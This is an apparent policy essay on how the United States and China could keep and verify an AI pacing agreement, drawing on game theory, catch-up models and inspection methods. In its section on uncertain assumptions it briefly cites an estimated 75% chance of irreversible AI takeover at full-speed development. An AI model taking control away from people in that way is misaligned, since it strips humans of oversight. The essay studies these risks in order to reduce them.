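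Tit-for-tat is safer but deters less. A government that cheats for one month gains 2 points. If the other side retaliates k months later by pressing ahead for a month while the cheater holds back, the cheater loses 3 points. Cheating is therefore unprofitable only if 3·d^k is at least 2, so d^k must be at least 2/3. (With a one-month delay, this matches Axelrod's threshold for tit-for-tat.) If d is 0.95, the longest tolerable delay falls from 13 months to seven.

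| Weight on next month (d) | Average months until the race ends | Longest delay under permanent retaliation | Longest delay under tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 3 months | 1 month |
| 0.90 | 10 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 0.98 | 50 | 34 months | 20 months |
| 0.99 | 100 | 68 months | 40 months |

These figures show that monitoring has to get faster as the expected end of the race gets closer. They do not predict how long a real agreement could tolerate cheating, because nobody knows the real payoffs.

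Fearon shows that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat. Suppose a pause preserves the American lead and is worth 3.5 points a month to the United States but only 2.5 to China. If cheating would bring permanent retaliation, the United States would keep the agreement even if its own cheating would take 19 months to discover, but China would keep it only if inspectors could catch Chinese cheating within nine months. A pause that protects the American lead therefore needs better monitoring of China than an even-handed one does.

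### What happens after a false alarm

Another weakness of tit-for-tat is that one mistake can start a long feud. Suppose both countries are holding back, and in March American analysts mistake an ordinary Chinese data centre for a secret training site.

| Month | United States | China | US points | Chinese points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Holds back | Holds back, but the US sees a breach | 3 | 3 |
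| April | Presses ahead | Holds back | 5 | 0 |
| May | Holds back | Presses ahead | 0 | 5 |
| June | Presses ahead | Holds back | 5 | 0 |

Because each government is now copying the other's last move, they will take turns retaliating until another mistake breaks the pattern. Meanwhile, they average 2.5 points a month instead of 3. A second mistake could restore cooperation, but it could also leave both pressing ahead for 1 point each. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that such mistakes drastically worsen tit-for-tat's performance, however rare they are. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players who make any mistakes at all do no better than two players who choose at random, who would average 2.25 points a month with these payoffs.

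Molander's remedy was for players to occasionally forgive a defection unconditionally. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) gives his formula, which sets the chance of forgiving a defection close to the smaller of (2R − S − T)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With the standard payoffs these are 1/3 and 1/2, so a player should forgive one defection in three. At that rate, a cheater loses 2 points to retaliation on average, exactly what it gained by cheating. After the false alarm in March, generous players would retaliate for two months on average before one of them forgave the other.

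Nowak and Sigmund reached the same figure in 1992 by simulating a population of 100 strategies in which mistakes were unavoidable and successful strategies spread. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) describes and reproduces their result. In most runs, strategies that nearly always defected took over. But if the population included a strategy close to tit-for-tat, that strategy gradually drove out the defectors and then gave way to one that forgave about a third of defections. When Grim placed the players on a grid, where they met only their neighbours and copied the most successful one, the best strategy forgave two defections in three. Governments don't replace their strategies in this way, so one in three seems the better starting point. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, generosity succeeded only after a stricter strategy had removed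 the exploiters, so it might make sense for Washington to be strict at first and more forgiving once China had a record of compliance.

A government that detects breaches slowly can forgive fewer of them. Molander's formula leaves out delay and discounting. If d is 0.95 and a breach is detected after three months, a government can forgive at most 22% of breaches before cheating becomes profitable. With a delay of six months it can forgive only 9%, and with eight months none. A country with poor monitoring would probably have more false alarms to forgive, but could forgive fewer of them without making cheating profitable.

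Contrition is another remedy. A contrite player that defects by accident keeps cooperating while the other player punishes it. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that generous tit-for-tat works very well against players who have not adapted to noise. If the other players have adapted, contrite tit-for-tat is even better at restoring cooperation quickly.

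Contrition would suit a case where a Chinese company exceeded an agreed limit without Beijing's permission. Beijing could admit the breach and let the United States press ahead for a month without responding, and the retaliation would end there. Contrition would help less with the false alarm in March, because China had done nothing wrong. Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a decision, but an AI agreement would also suffer from errors in observing what the other side did. Contrition could help with those only after Washington discovered its mistake and accepted China's retaliation as fair.

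A player using the Pavlov strategy changes its move whenever the last one led to a low payoff. Two Pavlov players recover from an accidental defection after a single round of mutual defection. But against a rival that always defects, Pavlov cooperates every other round, so it would be a poor choice against an expansionist China.

### Starting from a race

Generosity and contrition repair existing cooperation, but the United States and China would start from a race. Two tit-for-tat players who start by defecting will keep copying each other's defections unless one makes the first concession.

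In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, explains that it is part of an effort to reduce tension, and invites the other to reciprocate. It then carries out the concession whether or not the other side has agreed to anything. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. President Kennedy knew the book when he made his opening to Moscow in 1963.

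Osgood wanted these initiatives to continue for some time even if the rival did not respond at once, and the repeated game shows why. Suppose both countries are pressing ahead, and the United States holds back for one month before returning to copying China's previous move. A tit-for-tat China would slow down in the second month, just as the United States sped up again, and the two would keep alternating between fast and slow. If the United States holds back for two months, a tit-for-tat China joins it in the second, and both can then keep to the slower pace. With d at 0.95, this two-month experiment is worthwhile if the chance that China responds this way is more than about 5%.

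That figure is low because the model assumes that a side loses just one point for each month its concession goes unanswered. Two months would be a large part of a four- to nine-month American lead, so a real first step should be much smaller than a complete halt. GRIT also requires more of the United States than a standing offer does, because the United States would take a small step before China had accepted anything. A hedged strategy could combine the two by making a few minor concessions to show how the larger offer would work.

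### What would count as a matching step?

In the prisoner's dilemma both players choose between the same two moves, but the American and Chinese AI programmes differ in size, so their concessions would differ too. The same absolute limit on training would probably affect American companies first, because of the sevenfold gap in hardware. If both countries cut their training by a tenth, the United States would give up far more computing power but keep the same relative lead. Each government could sincerely believe that the other had failed to match its concession, and under tit-for-tat it would then retaliate, as it would after a false alarm.

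Delaying a release is the easiest step to observe, because everyone can see whether a new model is on the market. But it is a weak form of restraint, since a company can use an unreleased model to develop the next one. And if a Chinese company responds to a breach by publishing a model's weights (the files needed to run it), the company cannot take them back when cooperation resumes.

Postponing a training run serves the purpose of pace restraint more directly. But companies start large runs only occasionally, and an outsider may not know that one was due. A company short of chips could present an unavoidable delay as a concession.

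Limits on computing power are probably the best basis for tit-for-tat. Governments can express them as numbers, adjust them in small steps and reverse them quickly by letting a data centre run at full capacity again. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Better algorithms would also let a company do more within the same limit. Release delays would therefore be reasonable opening gestures under GRIT, and limits on computing could follow once inspectors could measure compliance. Osgood left the form of the response open, which would help at the beginning, but for tit-for-tat to last, the two sides would need to agree how much of one kind of restraint matches another.

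### Where AI strains the theory

Tit-for-tat depends on each side being able to see what the other did. Observers can see model releases and large data centres. Chips are harder to count, as the wide range of Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling shows, and better algorithms are harder to detect than chips. Governments could therefore enforce a limit on large declared sites much more confidently than a general promise to slow down.

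The theory also requires the rounds to continue. If a government could answer a breach only with its next major training run, the length of the development cycle would matter as much as the quality of inspections. With a monthly d of 0.95, a response six months away has a weight of 0.74, which is enough to sustain tit-for-tat, but the weight falls to 0.54 at 12 months, which is too low. Dividing a long pause into monthly limits would let each side respond sooner, though it would not reveal a secret project any faster.

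The rounds may also stop if AI becomes able to improve itself. March 2028, OpenAI's tentative date for AI to do a significant share of its research, is 15 months away. A government that expected the race to end around then would fall between the 10-month and 20-month rows of the table above, and tit-for-tat would fail unless cheating was detected within about five months. Uncertainty about the date helps, because if both sides knew it, they would have a reason to cheat just before it, and then earlier still.

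Tit-for-tat assumes that no single defection can settle the contest, and this is the assumption that AI fits worst. In the standard game, a cheater's extra points do not make it stronger in later rounds, so the other player can always punish it. Fearon warns that tit-for-tat may fail when actions now change bargaining power later, since retaliation may no longer hurt. Suppose secret progress lets a cheater earn 2 points a month instead of 1 once it is discovered. The longest delay in detection at which permanent retaliation still deters cheating then drops from 13 months to seven. If the cheater still earns 3 points or more a month, it does at least as well after discovery as it would have under the agreement, so even detection within a month will not deter it.

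Whether a breach could be that valuable depends on how long it lasts and how quickly AI progress compounds. A few hidden months of ordinary development would probably not be decisive, but the same months spent on self-improving AI might be. The American lead gives Washington some protection. If the United States is six months ahead and a secret Chinese project gains three months, the United States can resume development while still ahead. China has no such protection, because an American breach would widen an existing lead. Beijing therefore has good reason to demand faster warning of American cheating than Washington needs of Chinese cheating, and to doubt that matching America's speed after a breach would protect it.

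## How long can a leader hold back before its rival catches up?

If China secretly broke a pacing agreement, the United States would have to discover the breach and restart its own programme before China caught up. The economist Li Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* how much time that would leave. In the main example, a leader six months ahead can stop for 12 months before its rival catches up. But computing power keeps growing during a joint pause, so after two years a rival that cheated could catch up in less than six months. The response window, the time a country has to discover and answer a rival's secret advance before the advance becomes decisive, therefore shrinks even if both countries keep the agreement.

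### Catching a leader that has stopped

The follower in Gan's model advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Let a be the progress its own research adds each month, G the gap in capability, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower advances by a + δG each month. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows because the follower has less left to learn.

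Suppose the leader stops when the gap is G₀. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

The solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)·e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower kept its initial speed, it would catch up in G₀/(a + δG₀) months, which is how analysts usually measure the lead. The true catch-up time is longer because diffusion fades.

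Gan takes the main inputs from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. The AI Futures Project reasons that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress at first. By the formula above, a two-month American halt to get tit-for-tat started would use up 29% of the lead. A six-month halt would use up 69%, and the follower would need another six months to close the rest of the gap.

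Nobody has measured the diffusion share directly. If catching up still took 12 months, the share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. In Gan's full model, which adds growing computing power and AI that speeds up AI research, the share is 81%.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. In the full model, a leader that normally spends half of its computing power on making AI more capable could cut that share to about 0.86% and still stay ahead. At 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. But a leader close to the minimum would have almost no gap left, and so almost no time to respond to a surprise.

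The timing of a slowdown also matters. Ideally, the AI Futures Project would have outside assessors estimate the risk from each American company and have the government cap that risk, which would slow development most in its later and more dangerous stages. It also suggests letting companies use only older models for AI research. In Gan's simulations of a rival that keeps racing, the risk cap raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and the older-models rule raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late, so the follower catches up with equally dangerous AI and less safety knowledge. Holding AI research to a fixed 5% of computing power and giving 25% to safety lowers the chance to 41%. If these simulations are roughly right, a hedged strategy should include its deepest late-stage slowdown only when China is slowing down too.

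### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In the main example, computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles once a year. During a joint pause, both countries stop developing more capable AI but keep installing chips. A secret Chinese project that began in the second year would therefore start from the same capability as one that began on the first day, but with far more hardware.

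The time China would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. If inspectors took ten months to find a secret project, they would be in time to catch one that began at the start of the pause. If the project began a year later, China would catch up about six weeks before they found it. An agreement with a fixed deadline for detection would therefore become less safe every month.

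The AI Futures Project also worries about these chips, but because the accumulated computing power could make AI development extremely fast if an agreement collapsed. Freezing the stock of chips would help with both problems. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a freeze would stop it from shrinking. A freeze from the first day would also make the window somewhat longer than 12 months, because that figure assumes the follower keeps adding chips while it catches up.

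### The price of deterring a secret advance

Time to respond helps only if someone detects the cheating, and monitoring is expensive. Gan models this as a game in which the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. If inspectors discover a secret advance within the response window, the other country can restart its programme.

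The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. In the notation used earlier, each country gets R = 2.5 if both pause and P = 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, it gets T = 3.2 and the country that waits gets S = 0.6. The threat to restart is credible because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

Gan calculates these numbers from assumptions about what governments value. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control over AI is worth 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and development subtracts 0.8. If both pause, each has a 90% chance of keeping 3 (1 for survival and 2 for its share of control), so its expected payoff is 2.7 minus 0.2, or 2.5.

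Let m be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret project, in findings per month, and let w be the response window in months. The chance of discovering the project in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater gets P if inspectors find it in time and T if they don't, so cheating does not pay if

1 − e^(−mw) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The fraction on the right also determined the longest tolerable detection delay in the repeated game. Here it equals 0.7/2.2, or 32%. Solving for m gives m ≥ 0.383/w, so halving the window w doubles the monitoring needed.

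Monitoring also has to be acceptable to both countries. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each of them than a race, and Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Neither country will agree to an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Monitoring can be strong enough within that limit only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Most that both will accept (m) | Can cooperation hold? |
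|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.0556 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the burden of inspections would outweigh the value of the pause to either side.

Deterrence in this sense gives limited protection. At the start of the pause, the minimum level of monitoring would take 31 months on average to find a secret project, and it would miss 68% of them until it was too late. It works only because a 32% chance of ending up in a race is enough to deter a rival with these payoffs. Deterring an expansionist government that valued control more highly would require a greater chance of discovery. Washington might want to cut a secret project's chance of success to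 10%, in case it had misjudged Beijing. That would require a monitoring level, m, of 0.19, more than three times what either country would accept.

### What makes an agreement last

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time and finds the last month in which cooperation can hold.

| Assumption | Last month |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
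| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

If the cost of monitoring doubles, the countries need a window of 13.79 months but have only 12, even on the first day. Halving the cost protects almost all of the example's 36-month pause. After month 31.8, a cheater would not have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. Plan A's pause would last five years, so it would need cheaper monitoring, a freeze on chips or some other way to keep the window open.

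Matched safety research makes a pause safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the chance of catastrophe over a three-year joint pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same cut to the game's assumed 10% risk raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Requiring matched research is worthwhile as long as inspecting it adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring. This gives Washington a reason to make joint safety work part of the deal rather than a separate goodwill gesture.

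A leader can hold back for less time when its rival is more like it. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Cooperation between two such countries cannot start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. If they are also equally capable, a cheater moves ahead immediately, so whether and how long cooperation can last depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, but is never possible if it is six months.

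The main example may be too optimistic about how long a leader can hold back. Its follower relies so heavily on diffusion that its own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. Epoch AI's figures suggest that China has about a seventh of America's AI hardware. If Chinese researchers used it as productively as Americans do, then under Gan's assumptions their own research would proceed at 38% of the American pace. China could then catch up in roughly eight months, and cooperation would last between two and a half and eight months. China's hardware may be less productive than that, but the 12-month figure still deserves caution.

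### Would a wider lead help?

Export controls reduce the follower's own research, while better security and a crackdown on distillation reduce diffusion. Either way, catching up takes longer. When the catch-up time is twice the lead, cutting research or diffusion by 10% adds about 0.6 months. Gan also tests larger changes in the full model:

- Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3.
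- Cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months.
- Halving diffusion raises it to 14.9 months.

This is a formal argument for pairing controls with an offer of restraint. Controls make a pause safer to accept because they give Washington more time to discover and respond to Chinese cheating. If they slowed the growth of China's computing power, that time would also shrink more slowly. Protecting algorithms and models looks at least as useful as restricting chips, though Gan does not model what any of these measures would cost or whether they would work.

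Even large cuts add only one to three months, and only for one side. China also needs time to respond to a secret American advance, and chip controls do not lengthen that time. Gan holds this second window constant at 12 months. If it instead shrinks as computing power grows, and if 12 months of full-speed American progress would be decisive, then cooperation ends at month 12.4 because China no longer has enough time to respond, and slowing China further would not change that date.

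A wider lead might also make China less willing to cooperate. In the main example, each country would win half of the strategic control in an open race. If the leader would win 55%, the follower has less to gain from a pause and more reason to break out, and cooperation ends at month 10.8. At 60%, it ends at month 2.9, and at 45%, it lasts until month 25.7. Gan notes that a wider lead could therefore give the leader more time but the follower less reason to comply. The model does not connect these two effects, so it cannot be used to find the best size for a lead.

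Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which presents the Institute for Progress plan, predicts that a longer lead would give the United States more negotiating leverage as well as more time. Gan's results suggest that Washington should be careful about using that leverage to demand a larger share of the benefits. A deal might last longer if it gave China more than its position in a race would justify. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's discoveries in others. When the rewards of being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the rivals.

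### Which results depend on invented numbers?

The shrinking window follows from a simple mechanism and would appear under many assumptions, but the dates are much less certain. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and calls the other national values illustrative. The inputs about AI itself come largely from the AI Futures Project, which assumes, as an example, that AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in nearly everything. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if that transition happens at full speed.

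The payoffs in the game assume a much milder danger than this scenario does. When Gan uses the scenario's own figures, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A country that discovered cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible and even perfect monitoring can't deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can hold only from then until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends at month 0.1. How long cooperation can last therefore depends as much on how dangerous governments think AI is as on how well they can detect cheating.

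Another assumption is that catching up decides the race. In the simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the top-expert level first, at month 39.6, after it restarts. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the cheater can use it against its rival before the race ends.

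The benefits of pausing are uncertain too. A two-year joint pause lowers the simulated chance of catastrophe to 7% only if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If both countries run their programmes to completion, the figure is 79%.

Even when all the conditions for cooperation hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. If Washington expects Beijing to cheat, racing guarantees it a payoff of 1.0, while pausing brings 1.0 if inspectors find the cheating in time and 0.6 if they don't. Beijing can make the same calculation about Washington. Gan shows that two governments could keep an agreement, but they would also have to expect each other to keep it.

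*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Two AI companies choose how fast to develop, and disaster becomes possible when the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China. When the risk is low, both companies race. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pacing (developing no faster than safety research allows) can be self-sustaining, but pacing lasts only if hidden progress is discovered soon enough. For example, if safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development, a company that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and its rival cannot take that lead away.

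In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the risk is high, the companies keep to the safe pace however long progress stays hidden. In Gan's model, an agreement becomes harder to start when AI is very dangerous. The results differ because Gan assumes that a country always prefers an unanswered breakout to a joint pause, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that racing eventually becomes too dangerous for the company that does it. If Beijing came to see a secret sprint as a threat to China itself, an agreement could survive with much weaker monitoring.

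But better monitoring does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies that can only stop permanently. If news of a stop travels slowly, neither company stops, because its rival would find out too late to follow. If news travels somewhat faster, each company may prefer to wait until it has seen the other stop. When the companies trust each other only moderately, more transparency can eliminate an outcome in which both stop early, and detection must become even faster to restore it. Having both countries stop on the same date would remove the advantage of going second.

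### What happens when rivals learn how close they are?

Inspections might also reveal how capable each country's AI is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examine whether sharing this information makes a race safer. In their model, two states divide their effort between safety and speed. The winner deploys the technology, and the less effort it has put into safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states. A race is more "decisive" if a small advantage in performance makes a state much more likely to win.

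Learning a rival's capability can reduce the danger or increase it. States that find they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has room to be careful, while states that find they are close cut safety to win. In the most decisive race possible, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the harm it would suffer from losing, up to a maximum of 1. If that harm is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risks, but a leader that is 0.3 ahead has a safety level of a third, so its technology has a two in three chance of causing a disaster.

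Taking all possible gaps together, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. Keeping states ignorant of even their own capabilities is at least as safe as letting each know only its own, but it is hardly practical.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Credible information might have prevented much of that build-up. Information had the opposite effect in the case of the Sputnik satellite, which publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States sped up its own programme and launched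 a satellite four months later.

If AI begins to improve itself, the contest could become decisive, in the sense that a small lead would be very valuable. Disclosure would then be most dangerous if China were close behind and the agreement had broken down. Inspectors could reduce that danger by checking how each country uses its chips without measuring how good its models are. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model agreements, but they note that information can be more helpful when states can make their behaviour depend on each other's.

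Near-equality is also risky in Gan's model, because it leaves less time to respond. But *Before parity* argues that credible talks are unlikely until China has comparable capabilities. If so, by the time Beijing was ready to negotiate as an equal, an agreement would need more monitoring and might not last as long.

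## Can verification talks and export controls run side by side?

American export controls restrict the same chips that inspectors would have to count under a pacing agreement. Controls can make the count easier by limiting who owns advanced chips, but they can also make it harder by pushing China toward smuggled and domestically made chips. Smuggling leaves no public record, and Chinese factories are closed to foreigners.

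### What would inspectors have to check?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that the AI work a country declares follows the rules, and that the country is not doing other large-scale work in secret. For the first part, they check that each model came from the training run its developer describes and that its safety test results are genuine. For the second, they account for the time of every chip in known data centres and rule out hidden ones. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so most universities and small companies could carry on as before.

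*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across several smaller sites. Very few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the production line to a declared site. At each site, inspectors would count the chips and leave cameras to show that none had gone missing.

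A chip count shows how much a country could train, but not what it is training. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking the latter through "compute accounting". A data centre's operator keeps a register of everything its chips do, and inspectors test the register, for instance by rerunning part of a declared job on a computer that both sides trust. The operator must then show that too little chip time is unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run.

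To rule out a forbidden training run, inspectors may have to account for nearly all of a site's computing time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Suppose a declared site has 50,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, each doing about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The site has 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a forbidden run would need about 556,000 of them. Inspectors would therefore have to account for all but 1.5% of the site's time. With a limit of 10^26 operations, a forbidden run would occupy the whole site for more than six weeks, so inspectors could detect it with much less precise records.

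The draft treaty also requires any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about four years to complete a forbidden training run, but better algorithms could shorten that time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three to 60 each year. After one year, the same 16 chips could match the result in 16 months at the low estimate, or 24 days at the high one. Scher and colleagues therefore also restrict some AI research, and would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

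### Which methods are ready?

If the two governments signed an agreement tomorrow, they would have to rely mostly on people to verify it. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if the inspected country let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation and no complex technology. Intelligence agencies could also look for violations without the other side's permission.

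Most of the technical methods need years of research. The table combines the two assessments and adds what each method might give away.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips are at a declared site | Could start now | The site's location, layout and security |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Nearly ready, but effectiveness is unclear | Whatever the employees know |
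| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret orders | Governments already use it | Anything agents can find |
| Location checks on chips | Roughly where each chip is | Probably needs chips with better protection against tampering | The general area only |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been doing | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing | Little if secure, a great deal if not |
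| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Needs new devices and ways to analyse the data | Little if the analysis stays confidential |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether declared work adds up to the site's total activity | Needs sensors, sealed enclosures and trusted computers | How busy the site is |
| Limits on connections between chips | That separate groups of chips cannot train together | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Little, since inspectors do not see the code |

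Scher and Thiergart are especially hopeful about a device that would sit beside an AI chip, record what is in the chip's memory, and control which other chips it can connect to. The device's enclosure might destroy the chip in response to tampering. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. At that pace, a programme starting now might not finish until late 2028, after OpenAI's tentative date for AI to do a significant share of its research. Installing the device across both countries would take longer.

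Limits on connections could come sooner. For example, engineers could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but allow data in or out of the group only slowly. The chips could then answer users' questions but not join a large training run elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues recommend using several methods at once so that a cheat would have to defeat them all. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project in time. If their failures were independent, the combined chance would be 66%, about twice the minimum in Gan's main example, but they probably would not be. Staffing a secret project with a few loyal people, for example, would make both leaks less likely and interviews less useful.

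If the countries cannot trust any of the monitoring equipment, Barnett suggests that they could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. This crude approach would be easy to verify but very expensive, because the chips could no longer serve customers either.

### Why can inspections be too revealing?

An inspector who can prove that China is complying might also learn things that would help the United States defeat it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control.

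In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret while another monitors it. For a deal to work, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal (the security requirement).

The first requirement sets a minimum level of monitoring. Let λ be the chance that one month of secret work succeeds, and τ the chance that inspectors expose a month's work that has not succeeded. Let S be the value that a deal saves for the two states together, G the cheater's gain from success, c the monthly cost of the secret work, and d the weight on next month. The state does not cheat if

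d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − c.

The monitoring state can offer a reward of up to S for compliance and withdraw it if it detects cheating, so the left-hand side is the most the cheater can expect to lose. The right-hand side is the cheater's expected net gain.

Suppose d is 0.95, S is 2, G is 11 and c is 0.1. If a month of secret work has a 5% chance of success, inspectors need at least an 18% chance of exposing it each month. If self-improving AI raised the chance of success to 10%, inspectors would need at least a 44% chance of exposing it. The security requirement sets a maximum level of monitoring, and a deal is possible only if that maximum is at least as high as the minimum inspectors need.

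In Coe and Vaynman's account, a strong temptation to cheat does not by itself rule out a deal. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, it could keep opening up until cheating was pointless, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. They argue that deals fail because inspections also reveal other information.

Their example of Iraq shows how this can mislead an outside observer. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. Because of the obstruction, the United States could not be sure that the programmes had ended, and this uncertainty contributed to its invasion in 2003. If Beijing refused access to a data centre, Washington would have the same difficulty telling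 whether China was hiding a violation or feared how the United States would use the information.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted arms inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it wanted to be sure Germany stayed weaker. The great powers still managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspectors.

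The trade-off is worst when a weapon is small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspectors could check the first at a few large plants, but checking the second might take them into many military bases. Big AI data centres are like enrichment plants, but work on algorithms is more like weapons design because a small team can do it almost anywhere.

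The trade-off would also be worse for China than for the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a closed state more than one with a free press and privately owned facilities, because outsiders already know much about the open state. Most American AI data centres belong to companies, and journalists and investors follow them closely. A Chinese request for fewer inspections could therefore be sincere. But Barnett points out that any government might refuse to let a rival into a military data centre, and the United States has many military secrets too.

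Inspectors at an AI data centre might see model weights, customers' data, unpublished algorithms or evidence of military projects. Even a list of sites and chip numbers would help in planning an air strike or sabotage. Several of the methods in the table would limit this exposure. With network taps, for example, a sealed computer that both countries had examined could check whether the traffic between chips matched the declared work, and show inspectors only the result. Location checks could confirm that a chip was still in the right region without revealing its address. Connection limits need physical access but no access to code.

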